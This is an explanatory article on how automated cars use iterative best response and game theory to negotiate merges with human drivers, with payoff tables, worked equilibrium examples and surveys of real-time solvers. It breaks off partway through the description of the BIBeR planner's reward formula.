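# Iterative best response and tacit negotiation between automated cars and human drivers

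## Why merging with a human driver is a game

Iterative best response is a way of planning when several people's choices depend on one another. An automated car that uses it takes each nearby driver in turn and chooses the plan that suits that driver best while holding the others' plans fixed. It repeats this until the plans stop changing or time runs out. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Merging is a standard test case, and researchers have also applied game theory to roundabouts, junctions without lights and motor racing.

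For example, an automated car (the "ego vehicle" in research papers) might be coming down a ramp at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, with 120 metres of ramp left, which gives it six seconds to merge. In the lane it has to join, a human driver is following another car at the same speed, 25 metres behind. A five-metre car in the middle of that gap would have ten metres, or half a second of travel, in front and behind, which is too close for comfort. If the human drives 3 metres per second slower for five seconds, the gap grows to 40 metres, which is tight but ordinary for a merge in heavy traffic. Alternatively, the human can keep the same speed while the automated car slows down and merges behind. Either outcome works, but the cars could crash if both go for the same piece of road, and they waste ramp and time if both hang back.

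### Forecasting first, planning second

Automated cars often use one software module to forecast where other vehicles will be over the next few seconds and another to find a path that avoids those positions. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, call this predict-then-plan design a "pipeline" and say that most of the research literature followed it. They object that the planner treats the other cars as "unalterable moving obstacles".

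In the forecast used on the ramp, the human holds 20 metres per second and stays 25 metres behind the car in front, so the gap never opens. Every path into it comes too close to another car, so the planner rejects them all and brakes. The next gap looks much the same. The car ends up stopped at the end of the ramp, where joining is harder than it was at speed. The forecast may have been accurate for a road on which nobody tried to merge, but it left out how the human would have responded to a car drawing alongside with its indicator on.

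Roboticists call this failure the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes a robot that judges every way forward unsafe and stops, or makes pointless detours, although a usable path exists. Trautman argues that more precise forecasts would not solve the problem, even though uncertainty about each person's position grows with every step into the future until it covers the whole floor. A robot that knew each person's path exactly would still treat two people walking shoulder to shoulder as blocking its way, when in reality they would step apart to let it through. People cross crowded rooms by making room for each other, and the forecast leaves out this cooperation. In 488 runs in a university dining hall, a planner without any model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as Trautman's best cooperative one. Pedestrians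 can sidestep more freely than a car on a ramp, but *ALGAMES* (2021), a paper on a solver for games between vehicles, reports that predict-then-plan gets stuck in driving scenes too.

A car with the two-step design makes a fresh forecast many times a second, so the forecast changes as soon as the human slows down. That may be enough in polite traffic, but the human has to move first, and may be waiting for some sign that the car is coming. Caution can also make matters worse over time. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes how people quickly learn that they can push in front of a robot that always stops for obstacles, after which the robot does little except stop.

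The opposite mistake is to count on the human's reaction. Some planners treat the human as a pure follower who will accommodate whatever the car does, and Fisac and colleagues found that such planners can become undesirably aggressive. Some drivers will not make room. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) includes a ramp test in which the approaching vehicle refuses to yield. The planner had to infer this from the vehicle's behaviour, and it delayed the merge until the lane was safe. It had no collisions in 20 ramp runs. The car needs a model in which human drivers may respond to its actions for their own reasons.

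### Settling it by motion

Human drivers manage most merges by tacit negotiation, settling who yields through motion alone, without explicitly exchanging offers. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that traffic rules forbid a collision during a lane change in congestion but do not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to make the gap. Drivers can also communicate with hand gestures and headlights, but often prefer not to.

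Cars do much of their signalling through speed. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, classify road users' behaviour by its effects, and one action can have several at once. Slowing down makes room and signals that the other driver may take it. Speeding up gets a car to the merge point sooner and signals an intention to go first. Position also matters. *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023) hypothesises that a car trying to merge should place itself nearer the front of the gap, where the driver behind can easily see it. Edging towards the lane line shows intent more plainly, but risks looking like pushing in.

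Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, describe one such exchange from recorded motorway traffic. The merging car was ahead of the car on the main road but much slower. It accelerated while the other braked, which settled that the merging car would go first. The driver on the main road then stopped braking, while the merging car kept accelerating, which helped maintain the gap.

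The same three researchers also tested whether drivers can settle a merge through motion alone, in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023). Nine pairs of people drove towards a point where two lanes became one. They sat in the same room behind screens, wearing noise-cancelling headphones, and could only accelerate or brake. Nobody had right of way, and all 11 starting arrangements would have ended in a crash if both drivers had kept their speed. Out of 990 merges, 28 ended in a collision. In most of the others, one driver's first move was to accelerate and the other's was to brake, so the two had compatible ideas about who would go first before either acted. Pairs took longest to get off a collision course when neither had a head start. People can evidently merge using motion alone, though the task was easier than a real merge in some ways. The drivers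 saw the road from above, did not steer, and met the same partner 110 times, so they could have learned each other's habits.

### The merge as a table of payoffs

Researchers first used game theory to describe merging in human traffic. Earlier studies had mostly examined how cars on the main road affect the merging car. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, observed that the merging car also affects drivers on the main road, who often move over to give way, and modelled the pair as a "two-person non-zero-sum non-cooperative game". Non-zero-sum means that one driver's gain need not be the other's loss; a crash, for example, is bad for both. Non-cooperative means that the drivers cannot make a binding agreement, so each chooses for themselves. In Kita's game, the merging driver either merges or stays in lane, and the driver on the main road either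 gives way or does not.

A table with invented numbers shows how such a game works. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is the automated car's score.

| | Human eases off | Human holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges ahead** | 3, 2 | −10, −10 |
| **Car waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

A driver's best response is the choice that is best for that driver, given the other driver's choice. If the human eases off, the car's best response is to merge ahead, for a payoff of 3 instead of 0. If the human holds speed, its best response is to wait. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each driver, in which each choice is a best response to the other. The top-left and bottom-right cells are both Nash equilibria, and the human prefers the bottom-right one. The table alone does not determine which one the drivers will reach.

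Some payoff tables don't have this tension. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) gives the example of a car whose payoff is 2 or 5 for yielding and 1 or 3 for accelerating, depending on what the other vehicle does. The car should yield in either case, so it has nothing to negotiate.

Kita's model also assumed that the cars keep constant speeds through the merge and that the drivers have perfect information. Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, call both assumptions unrealistic for people who must rely on their eyes. Later models gradually relaxed them. In one by Liu and colleagues, which Kang and Rakha review, the merging driver tries to spend as little time as possible on the acceleration lane, while the other driver tries to avoid changing speed. Kang and Rakha's own model gives the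 merging driver three options (go now, let the other car pass, or overtake it and use the gap ahead) and the other driver two (yield or block). The drivers play the game repeatedly on the approach, and earlier rounds count towards the payoffs, which keeps the modelled decision from switching back and forth when the two cars are closely matched. The model correctly predicted about 86 per cent of drivers' choices in recorded American freeway traffic.

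### From tables to trajectories

"Yield" may describe a driver's action well enough for an analyst of traffic flow, but controlling a car also requires specifying when to start braking and how hard. So in the games that automated cars play, each choice is a whole plan, or trajectory, that lists the accelerations and steering angles for each moment of the next few seconds. A simple model of the vehicle turns that list into positions and speeds.

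Write $s_i$ for driver $i$'s plan and $s_j$ for the other driver's. A cost function $J_i(s_i, s_j)$ scores the result for driver $i$, and lower is better, so a cost is a payoff with its sign reversed. A bare-bones version for a merge is

$$J_i(s_i, s_j) = \sum_{t} \left[ w_p\,(v_{i,t} - v_i^{\text{ref}})^2 + w_c\,a_{i,t}^2 + w_s\,\phi(d_t) \right]$$

The first term penalizes lost progress, measured by the gap between the actual speed $v_{i,t}$ and the driver's desired speed. The second penalizes discomfort, measured by the acceleration $a_{i,t}$. The third is a safety term, in which $\phi$ rises steeply as the distance $d_t$ between the cars shrinks. The weights $w_p$, $w_c$ and $w_s$ determine how the driver trades off progress, comfort and safety. Only the third term depends on the other driver's plan, but that dependence is enough to make this a game.

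A car can treat merging as a game without driving selfishly. Fisac and colleagues stress that the car's behaviour depends on the objective its designers write, which can include courtesy or a penalty for making other people swerve. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) solves a merge among eight cars using a more competitive cost function, with a term that encourages each car to get ahead of the rest.

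The definitions carry over from the table. Driver $i$'s best response to $s_j$ is the plan that minimises $J_i(s_i, s_j)$ with $s_j$ held fixed. A pair of plans $(s_i^*, s_j^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for both drivers,

$$J_i(s_i^*, s_j^*) \le J_i(s_i, s_j^*) \quad \text{for every plan } s_i \text{ open to driver } i.$$

In game terms, the predict-then-plan design computes a single best response to a forecast of the human's behavior, without checking whether that behavior would serve the human's own interests. At an equilibrium, the human's plan must also be a best response to the car's plan.

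A driver in enough of a hurry will accept a safety cost, so most trajectory games also impose a hard rule, such as a minimum distance between the two cars. Whether one driver's plan satisfies this rule depends on the other's plan, so *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes each driver's set of permitted plans as $S_i(s_j)$, where $s_j$ is the other driver's plan. If the human plans to hold speed, for example, the automated car's set no longer includes merging ahead in three seconds. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium under this kind of rule, in which each driver's plan is the best of those the other's plan permits.

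$$s_i^* \in \arg\min_{s_i \in S_i(s_j^*)} J_i(s_i, s_j^*) \quad \text{for both drivers}$$

In *ALGAMES* (2019), the first paper on the solver mentioned earlier, each driver's cost depends only on their own motion, and only the collision rule connects the drivers. Such a pair of plans is hard to find. As *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2020) notes, numerical methods often look instead for points that pass a first-order test, which roughly means that no tiny change of plan would lower anyone's cost. A plan can pass that test and still have a higher cost than a very different one, such as going behind the human instead of ahead.

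The automated car's computer works out the human's plan as well as its own, using a cost function that the designers wrote or estimated for the human. The human takes no part in this calculation and may intend something else. The car's main protection against being wrong is receding-horizon planning, in which it plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the first part, then observes the road again and makes a new plan. The system in *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (2026) computes six seconds of motion, drives the first two, and repeats until the car reaches the centre of its new lane.

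Part of the negotiation also happens during those first two seconds on the ramp. Suppose the computed equilibrium has the car merging ahead while the human slows down. The human sees the car accelerate and drift towards the line. If the human slows down, the next calculation starts from a wider gap, which supports the plan to merge ahead. If the human holds speed, the gap has not grown and less ramp is left, so the new plan may be to merge behind. The 2019 ALGAMES paper simulated cars among others that did not follow the computed equilibrium, and found that repeating the calculation as often as possible still produced safe, adaptive driving.

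## The best-response iteration, step by step

Trajectory games rarely have an equilibrium that can be written as a formula, so the automated car's computer has to search for one. Iterative best response makes the search manageable because each step solves a standard problem, planning one driver's path around cars whose paths are treated as known.

### The procedure

For the automated car and one human driver on the ramp, the steps are these:

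1. The car measures where both vehicles are and how fast they are moving, and makes a first guess at each driver's plan for the next few seconds.
2. It holds the human's plan fixed and finds its own lowest-cost plan.
3. It holds that new plan fixed and finds the human's lowest-cost plan in reply, using the cost function that the designers chose for the human.
4. If there are more cars nearby, it solves for each of them in turn, always against the latest plans. One pass through all the drivers is a round.
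5. It compares the plans with those from before the round. If they have changed by less than a set tolerance, or if it has used up its permitted number of rounds, it stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.
6. It carries out the first part of its own plan.
7. It measures again and starts over from step 1.

The iteration can start from a crude first guess. *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2020) starts by assuming that nobody accelerates or steers. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the output of a trained forecasting model. After the first cycle, the car can also start from its previous solution. *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024), which concerns a different kind of game solver, reports that reusing the last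 solution reduces the number of rounds and stops the car from alternating between two quite different manoeuvres each time it replans.

Designers also differ on when to stop iterating. Käfer, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, stop when a whole round changes the sum of all the cars' costs by less than a tolerance, or when they reach a maximum number of rounds. Their simulation of six cars, two of them merging from a lane that ends, met the tolerance in two rounds. They suggest it would be better to test how much each driver could still gain by changing plan. Dai and colleagues do a similar test after every round, checking whether each driver's plan is still a best response to the others. *Cooperative Lane Changing in Mixed Traffic* (2023) uses both a tolerance and a limit on rounds.

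A car that must act many times a second may not have time to wait for the plans to settle. In *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing*, Spica, Falanga and colleagues (2018) run a fixed number of rounds, chosen to fit the available computing power, and then solve once more for the drone's own plan. This extra solve lets the plan take account of the newest prediction of the opponent and ensures that it keeps its distance from the opponent's predicted path.

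### Two cars and a two-second gap

A small example shows the whole loop at work. Suppose the automated car (A) and the human (H) are due to reach the merge point at the same moment, and it is already clear that the automated car will go first. They need to be two seconds apart when they get there. The car can arrive $x_A$ seconds earlier by speeding up, and the human can arrive $x_H$ seconds later by easing off. Each driver dislikes changing speed, and each dislikes any shortfall in the gap:

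$$J_A = x_A^2 + (2 - x_A - x_H)^2, \qquad J_H = x_H^2 + (2 - x_A - x_H)^2$$

Each driver's plan is a single number here, instead of a whole trajectory. To find the car's best response, hold $x_H$ fixed and look for the point where a small change in $x_A$ no longer lowers the cost:

$$2x_A - 2(2 - x_A - x_H) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_A = \frac{2 - x_H}{2}$$

The car therefore does half of whatever the human leaves undone. The human's cost has the same form, so the human's best response is $x_H = (2 - x_A)/2$. If the first guess is that the human does nothing, the loop runs as follows.

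| Step | $x_A$ | $x_H$ | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve for the car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Solve for the human | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Solve for the car | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Solve for the human | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.375 |
| Solve for the car | 0.6875 | 0.625 | 1.3125 |
| Solve for the human | 0.6875 | 0.6563 | 1.3438 |
| Limit | 0.6667 | 0.6667 | 1.3333 |

The new plans are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and so on. Each is on the opposite side of 2/3 from the previous one and half as far away. When both plans are 2/3, each driver's cost is $(2/3)^2 + (2/3)^2 = 8/9$, or about 0.889.

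The iteration stays at this point because the car's best response to 2/3 is 2/3, and so is the human's. If the car chose 0.5 instead, its cost would rise to 0.944, and if it chose 0.8, to 0.924. The same holds for the human, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

The same argument applies to any game. If a full round leaves every plan unchanged, then each driver's plan was already a best response to all the others. Conversely, at a Nash equilibrium no driver has a better plan to switch to, so the plans stay the same. Williams, Goldfain and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games*, state the theorem that a set of plans is a Nash equilibrium if and only if a round of the iteration leaves it unchanged. The argument assumes that each solve finds the true best response, which fast solvers cannot guarantee. Spica and colleagues therefore prove a weaker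 result for their drones: if the iteration converges, the resulting plans meet the necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium.

When the loop stops early, the result is an approximate equilibrium. After the six solves in the table, moving from 0.6875 to 0.6719 would lower the car's cost by only about 0.0005.

A gap of 1.33 seconds is shorter than the two seconds both drivers wanted. For either driver, the extra effort of widening it by another hundredth of a second would cancel out the benefit, so neither widens it.

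These numbers also depend on the cost function assumed for the human. Suppose the real driver minds slowing down three times as much as the designers assumed, so the true cost is $3x_H^2 + (2 - x_A - x_H)^2$. If the car gains its planned 2/3 of a second, this driver's best response adds only 1/3 of a second, and the gap is one second. Extra rounds would not help, because they would only bring the car closer to the equilibrium for the wrong cost function. With the right one, the car would have planned to gain about 0.86 seconds and expected only 0.29 from the human.

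### Taking turns or updating at once

The table shows sequential updating, in which the drivers revise one after another and each sees the latest plans. In simultaneous updating, all the drivers revise at once, using the plans from the previous round. If both cars start from zero in the gap example, both move to 1, then 0.5, then 0.75, and so on. These values are the same as before, but the two cars now overshoot together, so the planned gap swings from 2 seconds to 1, then 1.5, then 1.25, before settling at 1.33.

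In this example, each sequential round cuts the distance to the equilibrium to a quarter, and each simultaneous round cuts it to half. But two processors can compute both cars' responses in a simultaneous round at the same time, so with two cars the methods take equally long. With many cars, sequential updating is slow because each car has to wait its turn. Dai and colleagues, who update sequentially, list this as a weakness of their algorithm. They note that it could run in parallel if each driver used the others' plans from the previous round, though each round might then achieve less.

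Simultaneous updating can also cycle. In the payoff table for merging, suppose the first guess is that the car waits and the human eases off. The car's best response is to merge ahead, and the human's is to hold speed. If both switch at once, the new plans lead to a crash. The car's best response is then to wait and the human's is to ease off, which returns them to the first guess.

Williams and colleagues use the simultaneous form of the iteration and accept that it may cycle. They think this may not matter much on the road, because the vehicles keep moving, so the next plan starts from a different situation and may break the cycle. They also point out that the aim is to model the other driver, which the iteration may do without settling. Their tests offer only modest support. They raced an automated one-fifth-scale truck against one driven by a human, and the automated truck made some clever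 passes, but the rate at which it outperformed the human without colliding was not very high.

Updating the drivers in turn avoids this particular cycle, but the result then depends on the order. From the same first guess, if the car updates first, it chooses to merge ahead, the human's best reply is to ease off, and the loop stops. If the human updates first, the human holds speed, the car waits, and the loop stops. Käfer and colleagues found no way around this and list both the starting guess and the update order among the factors that can affect which equilibrium their method reaches. The real human driver does not know which order the software used.

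### What the number of rounds assumes

Stopping early saves computing time but changes what the car assumes about the human. Spica and colleagues treat the number of rounds as a useful setting. If the planner solves only once, against a fixed guess about the opponent, it is an ordinary predict-then-plan planner. With more rounds, it approaches the full game, in which each side has adjusted to the other.

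In the gap example, a car that plans against the first guess expects the human to contribute nothing and plans to gain one second. If it allows for the human's reply to that plan, it expects the human to contribute 0.5 seconds and plans to gain 0.75. If it also allows for the human's reply to this second plan, it plans to gain 0.6875. These steps resemble level-k reasoning, in which a driver assumes that the others reason exactly one step less deeply.

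More rounds do not automatically make the plan safer. Here, each round produces a plan in which the car does less and relies on the human to do more. If the human is looking at a phone and does nothing, the plan that assumed no help from the human leaves a one-second gap, while the equilibrium plan leaves two thirds of a second. The car would detect the shortfall as it replanned, but by then it would have less ramp in which to make up the difference.

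When two vehicles are too far apart to get in each other's way, the number of rounds makes no difference. Spica and colleagues note that in the drone race, the players' problems separate completely whenever the minimum-distance rule affects neither plan, and each drone flies as fast as it can.

Distelzweig and colleagues measured the effect of extra rounds in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. On a random selection of scenes with reactive traffic, their planner scored 61.88 out of 100 with no rounds, 89.89 after one, 90.43 after two and 90.92 after ten. Most of the first jump probably comes from ranking the planner's candidate paths rather than from interaction. The planner chooses among a fixed set of paths, and before the first round it has not ranked them, so it picks a slow and very cautious one. In the first round, the automated car updates before anyone else, so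 its choice responds only to the original forecasts. Other drivers' reactions can affect the car's plan only from the second round onwards, and these later rounds add about one point to the score while computing time rises from 183 to 257 milliseconds. Randomly chosen scenes may involve little interaction, so a test made up of contested merges could show a larger effect.

### Are the rounds a negotiation?

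Dai and colleagues describe the iteration as a "negotiation process" through which drivers work out where to go, in what order and at what speed. The gap example resembles haggling, in that the car offers a full second, the human offers half a second in return, the car cuts its offer to 0.75, and they approach an even split. Each side revises its offer in response to the other's last one, until neither has reason to change.

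But one computer generates all of these offers. The human never learns of the earlier offer in which the car gained a full second, and never agrees to contribute half a second. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes tacit bargaining as adversaries watching and interpreting each other's behaviour, each aware that the other does too. One of its examples is taking the right of way from a taxi. The imagined rounds do not fit this description because nobody observes them.

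When cars exchange plans by radio, the rounds of the iteration can be actual exchanges between them. *Coordinated Car-following Using Distributed MPC* (Shen, Dai and Huang, 2025) simulates cars following one another around a single-lane ring and compares two kinds of coordination. In "direct negotiation", the cars share their intended actions and revise them simultaneously, several times within one time step of a sixth of a second. Without radio, a driver can react to another's decision only in the next step, once it shows in that car's motion. After one car braked for six seconds, traffic returned to smooth flow much faster with direct negotiation, and two rounds were usually enough.

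A human driver has no such radio link, so the real exchange takes place across successive replans, as each driver sees what the other does. This exchange has far fewer moves than the imagined one. A computer can run ten rounds in a fraction of a second, but each real move uses up some of the ramp. In a simulator experiment on merging, Siebinga and colleagues found that people held a steady acceleration and changed it at distinct moments. Some of the moves were misleading, as when a driver braked briefly, then accelerated and went first.

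The loop also has no equivalent of a promise. Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, provided the other side can see that he has done so. In his example, a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then take $16,000 or nothing. In the gap example, if the car could convince the human that it would gain only 0.4 seconds whatever happened, the human's best reply would be to ease off by 0.8 seconds. That would lower the car's cost from 0.889 to 0.8 and raise the human's to 1.28. The loop cannot keep the car's share at 0.4, because once it predicts 0.8 seconds from the human, it solves for the car again and raises that share to 0.6.

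The iteration does not model bluffing because one computer holds both cost functions, so neither simulated driver has private information. A real human can speed up to look determined while intending to brake if the car keeps coming. A planner that uses only the human's current position and speed will plan around the extra speed without considering that it may be a bluff.

The car's plan contains no deliberate signals because the computer treats the human's plan as fixed when it solves for the car's. Edging towards the lane line to persuade the human to ease off would make the car's plan slightly worse and, by assumption, wouldn't change what the human does, so the best plan leaves it out. A car that is merging anyway will still drift towards the line, and the human may read that correctly, but the planner did not choose the movement for its effect on the human. Spica and colleagues had a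 similar problem with drones. Plain best response didn't reward a drone for blocking its rival, so they added a term to the objective that estimates how the drone's path would affect the rival's progress. The drones then blocked their rivals without a specific rule for it.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, object that most game models of traffic use only the cars' current positions and speeds and leave out earlier moves. In the gap example, if the human eases off half as much as the car predicted, the car's next replan will still predict that the human does a full share. Their model keeps a belief about where the other driver is heading and updates it from that driver's motion, so speed communicates intentions. They acknowledge that their first version was flawed because the belief grew more certain with every observation,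 even when the other driver kept switching between accelerating and braking.

Best-response planners can also learn from the other driver if designers add a way to do so. Distelzweig and colleagues' planner keeps a confidence value for each nearby driver. At each step, it checks whether the driver's actual motion was closer to the path predicted by the best-response loop or to the original forecast. If the loop has been more accurate, the planner lets that driver's simulated plan change more in each round. If the forecast has been more accurate, it keeps the plan closer to the forecast. In their lane-change tests, this improved the time-to-collision score, which measures how close cars come to hitting each other. The confidence value adjusts how much the planner relies on its model of a driver, but it does not correct the model's estimate of what that driver wants.

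## How a car computes best responses in real time

Each step of the iteration is an ordinary planning problem, and the difficulty is solving it fast enough. A car that replans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each plan. With two cars and two rounds of iteration, it must solve four problems in that time, or one every 25 milliseconds. Six cars and ten rounds require sixty solutions, which leaves less than two milliseconds for each.

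The problem also tends to have good solutions that are far apart. A merging car can go ahead of the human or behind, but the paths in between hit the human's car. Many solvers improve a plan by small changes, so they usually finish on the side where they started. *SGTP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on motor racing, reports that such solvers become slow and unpredictable when cars race close together, because the plan's quality and the time needed to find it both depend heavily on the first guess.

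### Trying thousands of manoeuvres

One way round this is to try many random manoeuvres. The one-fifth-scale trucks that Williams and colleagues raced in 2017 used such a planner, called best-response model predictive path integral control (BR-MPPI).

The planner starts from the position and speed of both trucks. Each truck works out its own from satellite positioning and motion sensors, and the two exchange positions by radio ten times a second, so neither has to find the other with cameras. For each truck, the planner keeps a current plan, which is a list of throttle and steering commands. To improve one truck's plan, it makes more than a thousand random variations, simulates where each would take the truck, and adds up the cost of each while the other truck follows its own current plan. The new plan is an average of the variations that gives cheap ones far more weight:

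$$U_i \leftarrow U_i + \sum_k w_k\,\varepsilon_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-S_k/\lambda}}{\sum_l e^{-S_l/\lambda}}$$

Here $U_i$ is truck $i$'s plan, $\varepsilon_k$ is the $k$-th random change to it, and $S_k$ is the cost of the changed plan. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to the lowest-cost plans. With $\lambda = 1$, three changed plans with costs of 10, 11 and 14 get weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If they change the acceleration by +1, +0.5 and −2 metres per second squared, the new plan's acceleration is higher by about 0.83 metres per second squared.

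The simulations are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel. The control loop runs 40 times a second. Each time, the truck carries out the first command in the plan, then shifts the rest forward by one step and uses it as the starting point for the next update.

Williams and colleagues saved more time by simulating the two trucks differently. They simulated the automated truck with a small neural network trained on 30 minutes of driving data, and the opponent with a 25-term formula that takes less computation. They reasoned that a rough model of the opponent is enough if it respects the main limits on how a truck can move, because the opponent's computed commands never reach a real truck.

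Williams and colleagues describe the races as the first between an automated vehicle and a human opponent in the real world. The automated truck entered corners faster and drove more consistently, while the human was faster on the straights. At the highest speeds, neither could pass unless the leader made a mistake. In one corner the human slid wide, and the planner predicted that he would leave the track. Instead, he recovered and cut across the automated truck's planned path, and the truck braked fully and steered clear.

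The cost function for these races would be unsuitable for a public road. The truck gained 5,000 points for taking the lead and lost 5,000 for giving it up. It lost 10,000 for a collision, but only when it was behind. When the collision penalty always applied, the truck had driven too cautiously and had often moved aside for the truck chasing it.

Averaging can steer a car straight into an obstacle if half of the good variations pass it on the left and half on the right. Li and colleagues' racing planner, SGTP, samples 128 variations of each car's plan but keeps only the best-scoring one that stays on the track and clear of the other cars. If none qualifies, it keeps the one that violates those constraints least. In each round, SGTP updates every car's plan using the plans from the previous round, and after two rounds it updates the automated car's plan once more.

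In 42 simulated races of three cars, SGTP took an average of 0.095 seconds per plan and at most 0.102. A planner that used the same iteration with a conventional optimiser took an average of 1.903 seconds and at most 4.153. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since Li and colleagues ran SGTP on a graphics processor and the conventional version used a general-purpose solver. They also tested a version of SGTP that had no feasibility check and averaged the candidates instead of picking the best one. That version won 57 per cent of its races and had a collision in every race it won, while the full planner won 95 per cent and had no collisions in the races it won. The full planner's win rates are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues set the opponents' reference speed 10 per cent lower to bring the cars together.

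SGTP also ran without collisions with up to ten cars, though only in 11-second simulated trials. It plans only 1.2 seconds ahead, and a merge takes several times that long. A longer plan would include more commands, so the same 128 samples would cover the possible plans more thinly.

### Searching lanes and gaps

Käfer and colleagues' planner, IBR-GCS, systematically works out which gap a car should take. Its inputs are every car's position, speed and lane, each driver's preferred speed and lane, and an initial set of collision-free plans. It divides the next nine seconds into 30 steps of 0.3 seconds.

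When it is one car's turn, the planner holds the other cars' plans fixed and marks the stretches of road that are too close to them. Suppose two cars will be 60 and 100 metres along a 200-metre stretch of the target lane, and the planning car must stay at least 10 metres from each. The safe gaps run from 0 to 50 metres, 70 to 90 and 110 to 200. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, then one step of 0.3 seconds later the gaps run from 0 to 56 metres, 76 to 96 and 116 to 200.

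Each gap in each lane at each step becomes a node in a graph. The planner links a gap to the gaps at the next step, in the same lane or a neighbouring one, that the car can reach within its limits on speed and acceleration. It leaves out links that would make two side-by-side cars swap lanes. A path through the graph describes a whole manoeuvre, such as staying on the ramp for eight steps and then entering the middle gap. The planner searches for the path with the lowest total penalty for departing from the preferred speed and lane, accelerating hard and changing lanes. As it searches, it also chooses the car's exact position and speed within each gap.

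The "GCS" in the name stands for graphs of convex sets. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A single gap is convex because nothing blocks the way between two positions in it, but two gaps with a car between them do not form a convex set. Optimisation over a convex set is fast and has no false minima, so the method confines the hard part of the problem to choosing gaps.

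That choice is still hard to compute because the car either uses a link or does not. IBR-GCS relaxes this rule by letting each link take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the whole problem convex. The result is a true best response if the solver returns only zeros and ones, but only an approximation if it returns fractions, such as half of one manoeuvre and half of another. Käfer and colleagues found the relaxed problem very close to the original in all their simulations. They cannot guarantee this in general, but they bound how far the result can be from an equilibrium when the answers are approximate.

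The graph is valid for only one set of plans. If the merging car plans to be 80 metres along when the other two are at 60 and 100, it closes the whole middle gap, and the cars behind it need graphs without that gap. So the planner builds a new graph for each car on each of its turns. In the merge of six cars on four lanes, two rounds required twelve graphs. Five other cars leave at most nine gaps across four lanes at any moment, so each graph had at most 270 nodes.

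Even so, the calculation took 297 seconds on a laptop, about 25 seconds for each best response. That is 33 times as long as the nine seconds of driving it covered, and to replan ten times a second, it would have to run about 3,000 times faster. Käfer and colleagues rebuild every graph from scratch but suggest reusing most of the previous one, since successive graphs often differ in only a few places. The model also simplifies real driving by assuming straight lanes, lane changes that take a single 0.3-second step, and exact knowledge of every driver's preferences.

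Some of the rebuilding is avoidable. Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, prepare one graph per vehicle that contains only the motions the vehicle can physically make. That graph doesn't depend on the other cars, so the computer can build it in advance and reuse it. Their planner searches for a joint plan for all the cars. Each time it extends the plan by a step, it checks each car's best response, and if any car could do better by changing only its own part, it discards that plan and all its extensions. The resulting plan is a true Nash equilibrium among the motions in the graphs.

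Finding an equilibrium takes much longer with more cars. On a two-lane road with the nearest goal, it took 0.034 seconds for two cars and 10.7 seconds for three. One case with three cars on a racetrack took almost nine minutes. Engle and colleagues therefore compute a plan once and follow it to the end, and they write that finding equilibria currently takes too much computation to replan in real time.

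Planners can run faster by considering fewer options. In *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory*, Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues (2025) simulated a scene of about five seconds in which an automated car turns left at a junction with a pedestrian and a human-driven car in the way. A planner that repeatedly optimised each road user's path in turn took 46.45 seconds. Their own planner took 1.01 seconds. It gives each road user a few possible headings, looks one step ahead, fills in a payoff table like the one for merging, and picks a cell that is a Nash equilibrium. It also assumes that everyone except the automated car keeps a constant speed, so it cannot represent a human who slows down to let the car in.

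### Reweighting ready-made paths

BIBeR (Bayesian iterative best response), a planner that Distelzweig and colleagues presented in 2025, collects a short list of possible paths for every vehicle before the first round. Each round then changes only the probabilities assigned to those paths, without searching for new ones.

A neural network called LAformer forecasts each nearby vehicle separately. It uses the map and everyone's recent motion to list five possible paths for the next four seconds, each with a probability. For the automated car, a rule-based program called SPDM draws curves to points on the current and neighbouring lanes, combines them with several target speeds, and gives the planner 128 candidate paths. The planner can then check once which pairs of paths collide or come too close, and use the results throughout the calculation.

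In round $k$, path $l$ of vehicle $i$ receives the reward

$$R^k_{i,l} = r_{\text{distance}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{progress}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{comfort}}$$

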